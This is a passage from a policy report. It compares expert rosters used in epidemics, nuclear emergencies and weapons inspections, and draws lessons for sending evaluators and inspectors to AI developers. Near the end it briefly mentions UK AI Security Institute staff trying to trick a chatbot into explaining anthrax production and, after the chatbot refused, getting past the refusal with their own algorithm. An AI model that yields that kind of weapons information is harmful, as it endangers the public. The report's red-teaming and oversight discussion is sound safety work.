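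In July 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded that WHO's response to Ebola had shown that it lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture to deliver a full emergency response. This criticism applies indirectly to GOARN, because WHO decides when the network's operations begin and end. A longer list of partners would not have corrected WHO's reading of the figures in May 2014.

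The epidemic also created needs that a roster of specialists could only partly meet. The Liberian study lists epidemiology, laboratories, clinical care, funerals, logistics, security and psychological support among the tasks, and finds that no single organisation could have covered them all. Poor infection control was the main reason the virus spread within Liberia's health system. A visiting expert can teach nurses to put on protective clothing, but they have to do it correctly every day after she leaves.

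The study recommends getting advance commitments from trained experts at current and future partners, which would go further than GOARN's present rules. Such commitments would have been little use in mid-May, when WHO was scaling the operation back, but they might have helped WHO build it up again faster.

The decision to scale back is also relevant to AI. After a dangerous incident at a developer, new reports might fall because the model is safer or because staff have stopped reporting. An organiser could keep a few evaluators in place until their own tests show which explanation is right.

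### COVID-19 in the Western Pacific

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger emergency than the Ebola epidemic, but GOARN sent far fewer people. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Salmon, Brinkwirth, Loi and Basseal, gives a worldwide total of 249 experts in 46 countries and areas between 1 January 2020 and 5 May 2023, little more than a quarter of the total for Ebola. The figure of 249 probably counts deployments rather than individual experts, because the paper gives the Western Pacific's 89 deployments as 36% of it.

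In the Western Pacific, 72 experts went on 89 missions to 12 countries and areas. Papua New Guinea received 29 of the missions, the Philippines 22 and China 19. Countries most often asked for help with epidemiology and surveillance, data management, laboratory work, and infection control.

| Period | Deployments to or within the Western Pacific |
|---|---|
| January to March 2020 | 24 |
| April to June 2020 | 2 |
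| July to December 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 30 |
| 2022 | 24 |
| January to 5 May 2023 | 0 |
| **Total** | **89** |

The fall from 24 deployments to two coincided with strict border closures, travel restrictions and quarantine. The first-quarter count included a joint team that went to China in February 2020 to study the response in Wuhan, so the fall somewhat overstates the effect of the closures, though it would probably still have been steep without that team. Deployments recovered in 2021, when the pandemic was far from over.

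#### Who was available

Senior experts who would normally have gone abroad stayed to work on the response in their own countries. Partners kept nominating people, but many nominees did not meet all the minimum requirements in the request, such as experience on an international outbreak team. GOARN had to deploy some people with very little field experience.

Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues suggest that the unqualified nominees may have been less experienced staff who were eager for an international mission. Focal points may also have put forward whoever was still available. Both explanations could be true, since eager junior staff may get their chance when senior colleagues are busy. In either case, the number of offers can stay steady while the nominees become less qualified, so a coordinator who counts only offers or deployments could miss a serious shortage.

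Countries requested longer missions during the pandemic, which reduced the supply of experts further because many could not be away for that long. The median deployment lasted 36 days and the average about 51. Experts said in their debriefings that people who stayed longer understood the country better and had time to win the trust of their local colleagues.

#### Getting there

Even after WHO had found suitable experts, getting them to the country was difficult. Airlines cancelled flights, visas took longer, and governments changed their rules on testing, vaccination and quarantine. Some experts fell ill or tested positive after being selected. This created a lot of extra work for the administrative staff who arranged the missions.

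Some focal points did not realise that deployments were still possible, and WHO's regional office had to keep explaining the process. This would have been one of the easiest problems to prevent. A roster's members need to hear in the first days of a crisis that it is still operating, or they may not look for anyone to send.

On the second mission to China, in January and February 2021, a joint team that included GOARN experts investigated the origin of the virus. Most GOARN missions help a government control an outbreak, so the government usually gains by giving the visitors good information, but an inquiry into origins can embarrass the host. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in March 2021 that the team had described difficulty getting access to raw data, and more experts would not have solved that problem.

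#### What the evidence can show

The account rests on records in GOARN's Knowledge Platform and on debriefings with WHO and the experts who deployed. Those experts are a good source on visas and working conditions, but a weaker one on why a director refused to release someone else. The study does not report how many requests went unfilled or how many senior experts declined, so it cannot show how much of the fall in deployments was due to closed borders and how much to a lack of experts. Salmon and Loi worked for the network, which gave them access to its records but also some reason to emphasise that it kept operating.

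The comparison with Ebola has similar limits. Many countries had their own specialists on COVID-19, and advisers could help by video, so the low number of deployments partly reflects less need for visitors. But the region's governments still made requests, and senior people still turned them down. I doubt that better management of flights and visas alone would have closed the gap.

#### The authors' advice

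Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues advise partner institutions to keep their own rosters of deployable experts, so that focal points don't have to wait for volunteers. They also recommend regular briefings for focal points and a survey of what each partner in the region could supply. Finally, they recommend more deployments from neighbouring countries, which would cut travel time and might simplify visas.

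An institute's own list would speed up the search. In a pandemic, though, the focal point might only learn sooner that her five best people were busy. The list would be more useful in an ordinary outbreak, when the right person is free but nobody has thought to ask.

Another of their proposals, having senior experts support less experienced colleagues remotely, does more to address the shortage itself. GOARN tried this when it sent two experts to the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands while a senior colleague advised them from a distance. Someone who cannot leave her institute for six weeks may still have an hour a day to give. One small team is too little evidence to show how well this works, but the arrangement is easy to copy, and AI evaluators already have the tools for it.

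### Why simultaneous demand is so hard to solve

A roster is like insurance in that members can help one another as long as most of them are not in trouble at the same time. Suppose 300 institutes can each spare two experts in a quiet month, and an outbreak strikes three countries that need 100 foreign experts each. The roster then has 600 experts for 300 places. If the outbreak strikes every country, each institute needs its own two experts and would like to borrow more, so there is hardly anyone to lend. Adding another 100 institutes would not help much, because they would be busy too.

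The real emergencies roughly follow this pattern. During SARS and Ebola, most of the network's partners were free to help, but during COVID-19 nearly every partner had an outbreak at home.

Even then, the worst weeks came at different times in different countries, so an institute could in principle lend people between its own waves of infection. The 30 deployments of 2021 show that some lending was possible. But a director who expects another wave next month has good reason to keep her staff. Lending them would put her own country at risk to help another, and her government would blame her if she guessed wrong.

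The most promising protection is probably to have some people whose main job is to work abroad, though a frightened government could still call them home. During the pandemic, institutes with an international mandate were better able to propose experts and support them on their missions. Their governments had already decided that foreign work was part of the job, so a focal point did not have to argue for it during the crisis.

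If an international agreement required checks in every country from the first day, national institutes would want their AI evaluators for the developers at home and would have few to lend. Unlike epidemics, however, many inspections can be scheduled. An agreement could begin with the largest developers and reach the others over several months, so that the same evaluators could work in several countries. Some developers would remain unchecked in the meantime.

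### Fukushima in 2011

Japan did not use RANET during the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the most serious nuclear emergency since the network began. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the north-east coast of Japan, and in the following days reactors at the plant overheated and released radioactive material. The chronology below comes mainly from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* and from a report by the agency's director general, IAEA (2011). Times are in UTC, nine hours behind Japan.

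| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 05:46 | The earthquake strikes. |
| 11 March, 06:42 | The IAEA activates its emergency system. |
| 11 March, 07:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's nuclear safety agency. |
| 11 March, 07:48 | The IAEA makes its first offer of help. |
| 11 March | Japan formally asks the United States for assistance. |
| 12 March | The IAEA repeats its offer and asks RANET members what they could provide. |
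| 13 March | An American disaster team with nuclear experts arrives. |
| 17 March | American aircraft take their first radiation measurements over the plant. |
| 18 March | The IAEA's radiation monitoring missions begin. |
| 26–31 March | A joint team from the IAEA and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization advises on food safety. |
| 3–12 April | IAEA reactor experts visit Japan and become the first international expert team at the plant. |
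| 24 May–2 June | An IAEA fact-finding mission of 18 experts visits Japan. |

The IAEA first offered Japan help two hours after the earthquake and was contacting RANET members the next day. It could not proceed because Japan never requested assistance under the Convention.

Twenty-two countries made offers of help through the IAEA, and by mid-September 163 countries and 43 international organisations had offered equipment or materials for the plant or for the people who had left their homes. Many of these offers were general disaster aid, so they are not evidence that dozens of countries had reactor specialists to spare, but they show that a lack of goodwill was not the reason Japan decided not to use RANET.

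#### The help Japan accepted

Japan accepted a great deal of help directly from other governments. The United States already had about 25,000 troops in the country and agreements with the Japanese government. A US Department of Energy team surveyed radiation from the air and on the ground, shared the data with Japanese ministries, and stayed until 28 May. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the United States committed 24,000 service members, 189 aircraft and 24 ships at the peak of the relief effort. Much of that effort was for the victims of the earthquake and tsunami.

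Nineteen countries offered money or supplies, such as protective equipment and radiation meters, through the European Union's civil protection system. A 15-person European team went to Japan to coordinate the distribution. Experts from China, France, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also went to discuss how to stabilise the reactors, contain radioactive material and deal with contaminated water.

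Representatives of reactor manufacturers and electricity companies also formed technical teams, and firms such as Westinghouse, AREVA and GE Hitachi supported the work at the site. People who design and run reactors had knowledge that many governments lacked.

#### Why RANET stayed unused

The most likely reason is that Japan had a quicker alternative. It already had agreements with the United States, which had forces in the country. A RANET mission would probably have required Japan to agree on terms with the IAEA and several governments while the reactors were overheating.

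Japan's officials were also poorly prepared to use the international system. The nuclear safety agency, the IAEA's official contact in Japan, did not seem familiar enough with the IAEA's procedures for emergency messages and assistance. Two of the main bodies in the response, the government's emergency headquarters and the health ministry, were not official contacts. The IAEA afterwards called for more training in how to request and receive help.

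RANET also lacked much of what Japan needed. After the accident, Japan proposed a new area of assistance for stabilising an accident site, and a way to register equipment with detailed specifications, including equipment from private companies. The IAEA adopted part of the proposal in its revised manual. So if Japan had requested help in March 2011, RANET members could have offered to measure radiation and treat patients, but the database would have been a poor guide to who could help regain control of a reactor. The network was inactive for the immediate reason that Japan made no request, but the gap in the database gave Japan less reason to make one.

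#### Trouble receiving help

Even the direct help ran into difficulties, because Japan had made few plans for receiving it. The economy ministry's manual for nuclear disasters did not cover how to accept foreign support. From mid-March to early April, one official in the nuclear safety agency's international office coordinated all the relief supplies for the accident alongside other duties. Work went more smoothly after the office assigned a second person in early April and two more in mid-April.

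Donors complained that replies were slow and that their cargo was waiting. The delays arose partly because the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, was running out of storage space and became more careful about what it accepted. The nuclear safety agency then leased warehouses near Narita airport so that it could accept offers before deciding who would use the goods. Japan also turned down some offers for good reasons. For example, some equipment needed special training, and Japan already had iodine tablets in stock.

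*Responding to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, an article from AFSA, the association of American diplomats, reports that the American disaster team offered a package already certified under international standards, which helped an unprepared government accept it quickly. This is a fairly strong argument for vetting teams before an emergency, although the source is close to the American government, whose work it praises.

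Information was harder to get than permission to enter Japan. On 14 March, American officials asked to place nuclear experts in the prime minister's office because they were not learning enough about the reactors. The Japanese government hesitated, agreed around the 15th, and admitted the experts from the 16th. The government itself had incomplete information, and the officials who understood the plant were busy with the accident. On 17 March the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still short of information, advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles (80 km) from the plant, while Japan's evacuation zone had a radius of 20 km. Communication improved considerably after the two governments began regular meetings on 22 March.

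Although the United States was a close ally with forces in the country and a formal request for help, arranging a reliable exchange of information took eleven days. Outside evaluators who arrived at an AI company during an incident would probably have the same trouble even if everyone there wanted to cooperate, because the engineers who could answer their questions would be trying to fix the problem. A receiving plan would help, for example by naming someone to deal with the visitors and specifying which records they would see on the first day.

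#### The IAEA's own staff

The IAEA sent missions to Japan by agreement with the government rather than under the Convention. Between 18 March and 18 April, its four monitoring teams took measurements inside and outside the evacuation zone and in the Tokyo area, which helped to check the much more extensive Japanese data. The teams also pointed out that it was important to combine all of Japan's measurements in one contamination map. By mid-May, more than 150 professional and 50 support staff from across the agency had volunteered for shifts in the emergency centre at headquarters.

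The IAEA's volunteers were a kind of internal roster. They came from every department, including nuclear safeguards, and the agency had trained staff for these roles beforehand. It could call on them without negotiating with another employer. An organisation that runs an outside roster for AI should probably train its own staff in the same way, so that they can start work while it is still sending requests to other employers.

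### Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine has lasted far longer than the emergencies RANET's teams prepare for. Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant in March 2022. The IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022, and at Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants and Chornobyl since January 2023. Other countries have used RANET mostly to send equipment to Ukraine.

This division of labour makes sense. A government can donate a radiation monitor without sending an employee into a war zone, and the monitor remains useful after delivery. At the plants, the IAEA needs people whom both Ukraine and Russia will tolerate. Its own staff answer to an international agency, whereas a RANET team comes from a particular government, to which either side might object.

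The continuous presence required 86 staff rotations in 2024, or about one every three weeks at each of the five sites. A roster could in principle supply people for stays of that length, but it would have to do so every month for years, leaving its members less and less time for their usual jobs. An agreement that required inspectors to stay at AI data centres would create the same steady demand. It would need permanent staff, with a roster to cover illness and busy periods.

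The IAEA has repeatedly reported that its team stationed at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant could not enter some areas it had asked to visit, including parts of the turbine halls. Russia, as the occupying power, can therefore choose what the team does not see. The team is still valuable because it can report on power cuts, explosions and staffing, which outsiders would otherwise know about only from the two sides in the war.

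Foreign support has also included training. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, many Ukrainian experts have taken part in activities that Japan expects to strengthen Ukraine's ability to respond to nuclear and radiological emergencies. Training may help more in the long term than lending experts, because the Ukrainians will remain after the foreign experts leave.

### Weighing the cases

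The table separates a lack of suitable experts from problems with the request and problems with access.

| Emergency | Too few suitable experts | Late or absent request or call | Blocked access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Possibly, but not the main cause of delay | Not the main cause | Yes, in Guangdong until 2 April |
| Ebola in West Africa | Probably not at the start | Yes, WHO scaled back too early | Not the main cause |
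| COVID-19 in the Western Pacific | Yes, senior experts stayed at home | Some focal points thought deployments had stopped | Yes, through border closures and, for the origins team, limited data |
| Fukushima, 2011 | RANET did not list the reactor help Japan needed | Yes, Japan made no request under the Convention | Yes, to information in the first days |
| Ukraine since 2022 | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Yes, to parts of Zaporizhzhya |

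Judging by what followed, late or absent requests seem to have done the most damage in West Africa. Nobody can know how many infections a larger team would have prevented in June and July 2014, but the epidemic was smaller then and easier to control. At Fukushima, the lack of a request probably mattered less because Japan got help by other routes.

The evidence on access is the most convincing. In Guangdong and at Zaporizhzhya, the experts were ready or already on site, and someone with authority over the site kept them from seeing what they wanted. The evidence of a shortage during COVID-19 is also believable, but it comes from debriefings and includes no count of the people who could not go.

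A coordinator can fix some of these problems without anyone's permission. WHO could have kept its team in West Africa longer and told focal points sooner that deployments were continuing during the pandemic. But it could not force access to Guangdong or overrule a government that wanted to keep its best epidemiologists at home. The designers of an AI roster would face the same limits, and would need help from whoever wrote the agreement to solve problems of access.

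These cases, however, overrepresent large disasters, which attract inquiries and academic articles. Small operations may get only a line or two. WHO's timeline of GOARN's work, for example, records that four experts went to Papua New Guinea for a polio outbreak in 2018 and gives their specialties. Most of the network's operations in the Western Pacific were about that size. If small operations usually go well, the famous cases make the networks look worse than they are.

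The selection of cases could also hide shortages of experts. When a request goes unfilled, there is no mission, so nobody writes a report or debriefs an expert. A government's refusal to let a team into a province or a power station is much more likely to make the news. Shortages are therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest, particularly in small emergencies, and SARS and Fukushima don't show that an AI roster could count on having enough people.

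## Weapons inspection records: rosters used where the host may object

The United Nations has kept rosters of experts for investigations that the host government might resist. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) trained a roster before it had permission to enter Iraq, and it had about a hundred inspectors there within five weeks of the first arrivals. The UN Secretary-General has a separate roster for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Secretary-General's only such investigation since 1992, in Syria, used people from two standing organisations instead.

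### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 km. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. According to UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on people lent and paid by governments. This was a natural way to begin, because many people who can recognise a missile engine or a nerve agent plant work for governments.

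The drawback was that the inspectors still depended on their governments. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams in Iraq for three years. The report, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, cited US government employees and documents and said that UNSCOM, the UN agency, had not known. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's former head, denied that the agency had facilitated spying. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can provide cover for an operation without knowing about it.

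Åke Sellström, a Swedish inspector with UNSCOM, also thought that some of his colleagues had probably spied for their governments. The NZ Herald reports that he recalled one team member who made too many copies of documents and others who visited their embassies at night, which was not really allowed. He only suspected this, but he was well placed to notice such behaviour.

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let it return. The spying allegations made this refusal easier to defend, though Iraq had plenty of other reasons to keep inspectors out.

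In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC through resolution 1284, on which France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. The resolution made the new inspectors international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. They could not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments could not try to influence them. The UN paid them from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, as UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* explains.

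This independence made it harder to keep experienced staff. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. The Arms Control Association reported that negotiators had removed wording from the resolution that would have explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to employ them. It also described worries that, without UNSCOM's institutional memory, the new inspectors would be worse at spotting discrepancies in Iraq's declarations.

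### UNMOVIC's trained roster

UNMOVIC planned to keep a fairly small permanent staff and add people from a roster when it needed larger inspection teams. Experts had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining the roster and received a UN contract when called up. The commission would accept unpaid experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval. GOARN's rules on pay and training are roughly the opposite.

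The training covered weapons technology, civilian industry, monitoring methods and safety. It also prepared inspectors to deal with national sensitivities and hostile situations. Advisers invited by the host would need that preparation less often. The sixth basic course, in October and November 2002, lasted almost five weeks and had 54 participants. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, including 49 headquarters staff.

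The table combines UNMOVIC's reports with briefings published by the IAEA.

| Date | Professional staff at headquarters | Experts on the roster | UNMOVIC inspectors in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2001 | 46 | 180 | 0 |
| End of November 2002 | 73 | 267 | 11 |
| Late December 2002 | Not given | Not given | 99 |
| End of February 2003 | 75 | Not given | 84 |

UNMOVIC had 180 trained people available a year before it could send any of them to Iraq. Iraq refused inspections for nearly three years before announcing on 16 September 2002 that it would accept them. The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November, strengthening the inspectors' powers.

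The first 11 inspectors landed on 25 November and began work two days later. They all came from headquarters in New York, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), and people from the roster were to follow. By late December, the IAEA counted 99 UNMOVIC inspectors in Iraq, along with six of its own.

If the first 11 were still there, at most 88 of the 99 came from the roster. That is about a third of the 267 people on it, some of whom were support staff. A larger share may have been ready to go, because UNMOVIC wanted only about 100 inspectors. Unlike the GOARN survey, the one-third figure counts people who went. Iraq had announced its change of mind ten weeks before the first team arrived, so the experts had good reason to expect the call.

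### What the right of entry achieved

In its first three months in Iraq, UNMOVIC made more than 550 inspections at roughly 350 sites, 44 of them new. The sites included factories, universities, presidential sites and private houses. UNMOVIC gave no notice of any inspection and got prompt access in virtually every case, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The inspectors saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

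Those are the commission's own figures, but it had little reason to flatter Iraq and criticised it on other matters in the same report. UNMOVIC had a right to interview Iraqi officials without a government observer present. It asked 28 people, and all of them refused at first. Three changed their minds after Iraq promised to encourage people to accept. Inspectors with a right of entry may therefore still be unable to interview people who are afraid to talk.

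Getting inspectors in also depended on outside pressure. Resolution 1284 had given UNMOVIC a right to immediate and unrestricted access in 1999, but Iraq ignored it. In a speech published by the United Nations (2003), Hans Blix, the commission's chairman, told the Security Council that Iraq gave way only after appeals from the Secretary-General and Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. Once Iraq had agreed, UNMOVIC's preparation helped it start work 19 days after resolution 1441, within the 45 days the Council had allowed.

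The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion. The roster had supported inspections for less than four months, so we can't tell from the record how long its members' usual employers would have kept releasing them.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The second case has a longer history and far fewer missions. In the early 1980s the Secretary-General sent experts to investigate reports of chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The accused governments would not cooperate, so the experts could not visit the sites and reached no firm conclusion. But Iran asked for an investigation of Iraqi attacks on its territory, and the experts who went there confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons.

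The UN General Assembly made the arrangement permanent in 1987. It is now called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs it. Any UN member can ask for an investigation if it has credible information about an attack. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours whether to investigate and, if so, send a team within another 48. The decision does not need a vote in the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto it.

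Some states oppose that independence. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) describes a 2020 Russian draft resolution that would have sent all allegations of biological weapons use through the treaty that bans them, and so potentially to the Security Council. States rejected it by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, because it feared Western dominance there.

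The Mechanism has no power to enter a country by force. Under its guidelines, UN members should give the team rapid access, but the team has to negotiate the terms with the host before it travels.

#### Who is on the roster

Governments nominate people and laboratories in three categories. Expert consultants advise the Secretary-General, qualified experts may go on a mission, and analytical laboratories test the samples. The UN first called for names in March 1988, and 21 states replied. In July 2026 the roster had 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). The number of qualified experts had fallen from 660 seven months earlier.

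The roster's members are unevenly spread across regions. In November 2024 the group of Western European and other states supplied 250 of the 637 qualified experts, or 39%. Latin America and the Caribbean supplied 47 experts and only one laboratory. A team drawn heavily from one group of countries may find it harder to persuade other countries that its findings are impartial.

Far fewer people have been trained than are on the roster. UNODA launched its current training programme in 2022 and held its seventh basic course, for 16 experts, in July 2026. If all seven courses were that size, about 112 people have taken one, equal to 17% of the qualified experts, though some may since have left the roster. Others have attended courses that governments have offered since 2009. Jakob and colleagues conclude that much more training is still needed and that turnover makes this need harder to meet.

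UNMOVIC also held seven basic courses, but trained more than three times as many people as the Mechanism. It had Iraqi oil money and only one country to prepare for. The Mechanism's courses depend on donations (Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom paid for the one in July, and South Africa hosted it), and its experts might have to investigate anything from a nerve agent to a crop disease. UNODA therefore lists people first and trains as many as it can afford. The resulting roster is long, but if the Secretary-General wanted people who already knew the procedures, he could choose from only a small part of it.

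Germany has organised two large field exercises to test the Mechanism. For the first, in 2014, the organisers tried a Danish idea of assigning separate parts of the investigation to small teams from different countries, whose members were already used to working together. They later dropped it as unfeasible. In the second exercise, which ended in 2022, the head of mission formed teams from individual experts. This suggests that ready-made teams are not always better than individuals, although Jakob and colleagues do not explain what went wrong.

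#### How often it has been used

The Secretary-General has used the Mechanism three times since its founding, apart from the work in Iran that continued into 1988. In 1992 experts went to Mozambique, where they could not confirm a chemical attack, and to Azerbaijan, where they found no evidence of one. Armenia had requested the Azerbaijan investigation to clear its name. The third investigation was in Syria in 2013. Nobody has used the Mechanism to investigate a biological attack.

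At that rate, most people on the roster will never go on a mission, and an expert may wait 20 years for a single case.

### Syria in 2013

On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate a chemical attack the day before at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on its opponents. France and the United Kingdom then asked for an investigation of that attack and others. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a mission on 21 March and chose Sellström to lead it.

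The mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), lists 19 people: Sellström, 13 in a component from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors, and five in a component from WHO. It lists none of them as members of the Secretary-General's roster. Some may have been on it, but they joined the mission because Ban had asked the two organisations for help. The samples went to laboratories the OPCW had already approved.

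So the Mechanism's best-known success is not evidence that its roster works. Ban had good reason to turn to the OPCW, whose inspectors were already trained for this kind of investigation. A biological attack would test the roster harder, because no organisation has a comparable inspectorate for biological weapons and the roster would have to supply most of the team.

#### Five months of waiting

| Date in 2013 | What happened |
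|---|---|
| 21 March | Ban sets up the mission. |
| 2 April | The team assembles in The Hague. |
| 7 April | An advance team arrives in Cyprus. |
| 12 May | The advance team leaves Cyprus. |
| 13–14 August | The UN and Syria agree on terms. |
| 18 August | The mission travels to Damascus. |
| 26–29 August | The team investigates the attack on Ghouta. |

It took 12 days to assemble the team and another 138 to get it into Syria. On 10 April Ban announced that arrangements for the advance team were in place, and it could have left within 24 hours (UN News Centre, *Advance team for UN weapons probe ready within 24 hours to deploy*, 2013). The mission's report suggests that the scope of the investigation was one obstacle. The UN kept telling Syria that it had to consider every credible allegation, including those made by other governments.

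Syria had requested the investigation itself, so even a host that invites inspectors may not give them quick access when the findings could go against it. The team used some of the wait to train, plan its interviews and gather evidence in Turkey. But an employer who had lent an expert for six weeks would have wanted her back long before August, whereas OPCW and WHO staff could presumably return to their ordinary work.

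The wait also destroyed evidence. Fighting kept the team from ever reaching Khan Al Asal, and by September any samples from the ground there would have been almost worthless. The team was already in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the city's Ghouta area on 21 August. It started work at the sites five days later, during daily five-hour ceasefires, and published its findings on the attack within a month.

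Governments reported 16 incidents, and the mission investigated seven of them. Jakob and colleagues count four incidents in which the mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but the mission's covering letter lists five: Ghouta, Khan Al Asal, Saraqueb, Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya.

### Evidence that has to survive a hostile reader

A team helping a willing host needs accurate measurements. An inspector must also be able to prove that nobody tampered with them, because the accused party will look for any reason to reject the result. The record of who held each sample, and when, is called the chain of custody.

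In Syria, the mission recorded each sample as it was taken, with a witness present, and then sealed it. Team members supervised the samples' transport to a first laboratory, where staff checked the seals, divided each sample, resealed the portions and sent them to other laboratories. There was a signed receipt for every transfer. The Mechanism's guidelines call for two laboratories to analyse the samples, with a third in reserve in case they disagree.

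These rules led the mission to set aside results that may well have been correct. Russia gave it a report of sarin at Khan Al Asal, and France gave it one of sarin at Saraqueb. The mission studied both but could not verify who had handled the samples. For Saraqueb it had better evidence of its own. Its members had watched doctors in Turkey take tissue during a woman's autopsy, and most of the organs showed signs of sarin.

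After the incident at Ashrafiah Sahnaya, blood that the Syrian government said it had taken on 25 August tested positive for sarin. The mission's own samples, taken five days and one month after that date, tested negative. DNA testing confirmed that the blood came from the same people, but it couldn't show when the government had drawn it.

The need for such records affects who can serve. A good chemist who has never documented a sample for a hostile audience could ruin a case even if the science is correct. UNODA's basic course therefore covers interviewing and the chain of custody as well as laboratory safety. The organisers of the 2022 exercise also wanted more experts in interviewing, communication and media analysis on the roster.

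### Secrecy and nationality

Inspectors have to prevent the host from learning which site they will visit next, and they also have to protect the host's secrets from outsiders. UNMOVIC restricted sensitive information to people who needed it. Governments could give it intelligence but were to receive none in return. According to the Washington Institute, only the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence received this intelligence directly, and they passed on what the inspectors needed.

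The commission still depended on governments in other ways. About a dozen gave it information, and the United States and France flew surveillance aircraft for it. UN contracts removed the inspectors' most obvious conflict of interest, but a government could still influence the search by choosing what to tell them.

Experts can be excluded because of their nationality alone. Diplomats told The Local in 2013 that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had barred the five permanent members of the Security Council from taking part in the UN's chemical weapons inspection in Syria, and Russia made its irritation clear. Excluding all five meant that Ban did not have to choose between Russia, Syria's ally, and Syria's critics. It also ruled out countries with some of the most experienced weapons specialists, so a roster for contested inspections needs several people with each skill, drawn from different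 countries.

UNODA keeps the names and nationalities of its roster members confidential and publishes only regional totals. This protects the experts, but outsiders can't check whether the list would still have enough suitable people after a political dispute ruled some of them out.

### Whether to borrow inspectors

The case for borrowed experts is stronger than UNSCOM's reputation suggests. Someone who works on missiles every day will usually know more about current designs than someone who left the field five years ago to become an inspector. If her government keeps paying her, the inspectorate can afford more people, and it can send her home when the work is finished. UNSCOM's borrowed staff also built up knowledge of Iraq that its successor could not easily replace.

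Even a scrupulous inspector may hesitate to report something that would embarrass the government that pays her and will decide her next promotion. Inspectors who spy for their governments can discredit all the others, because even a few credible cases will give the host an excuse to refuse the whole team.

UNMOVIC's compromise kept many of the advantages of borrowing experts. Those on its roster could stay in their usual jobs until called, and then worked under a UN contract. But a contract of a few months can't remove every loyalty, because the inspector may return to a defence ministry afterwards, just as an AI inspector might return to a rival developer. UNMOVIC's reports also can't rule out that some of its inspectors passed information home.

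The comparison with UNSCOM also doesn't show that UN contracts won better access. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years despite its new staffing rules, then admitted it under threat of war. The better argument for the contracts is that they took away one of Iraq's excuses.

Borrowing experts is less risky when they analyze data away from the site. In February 2003 UNMOVIC invited missile experts from China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and the United States to its headquarters to assess data on two Iraqi missiles. They found that every version of the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than 150 km, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it. The experts worked outside Iraq, so they had no chance to plant listening devices there, and because six countries took part, it would have been hard for any one of them to slant the result.

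## AI evaluation today: who could be put on a roster and what they have done

Most AI evaluators test a model from their own offices, through a connection that its developer provides, much as the missile experts assessed Iraq's data from New York without having to enter a factory. By late 2026 several governments employed such evaluators, and the European Union had appointed a panel of 60 experts it could call on. AI inspectors barely exist as a profession, because governments have not yet agreed on a rule for them to enforce.

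### The national institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, lists more than 100 technical staff on its website, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The figure may be out of date, because the same page lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, while *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) names Henry de Zoete as chief executive.

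Many of the staff used to work for AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm.

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill. Each developer can therefore refuse AISI, just as a host government can refuse GOARN or RANET. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that AISI attracts good people although it pays less than the private sector.

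The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has apparently renamed it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST uses the initials CAISSI in places on its website.

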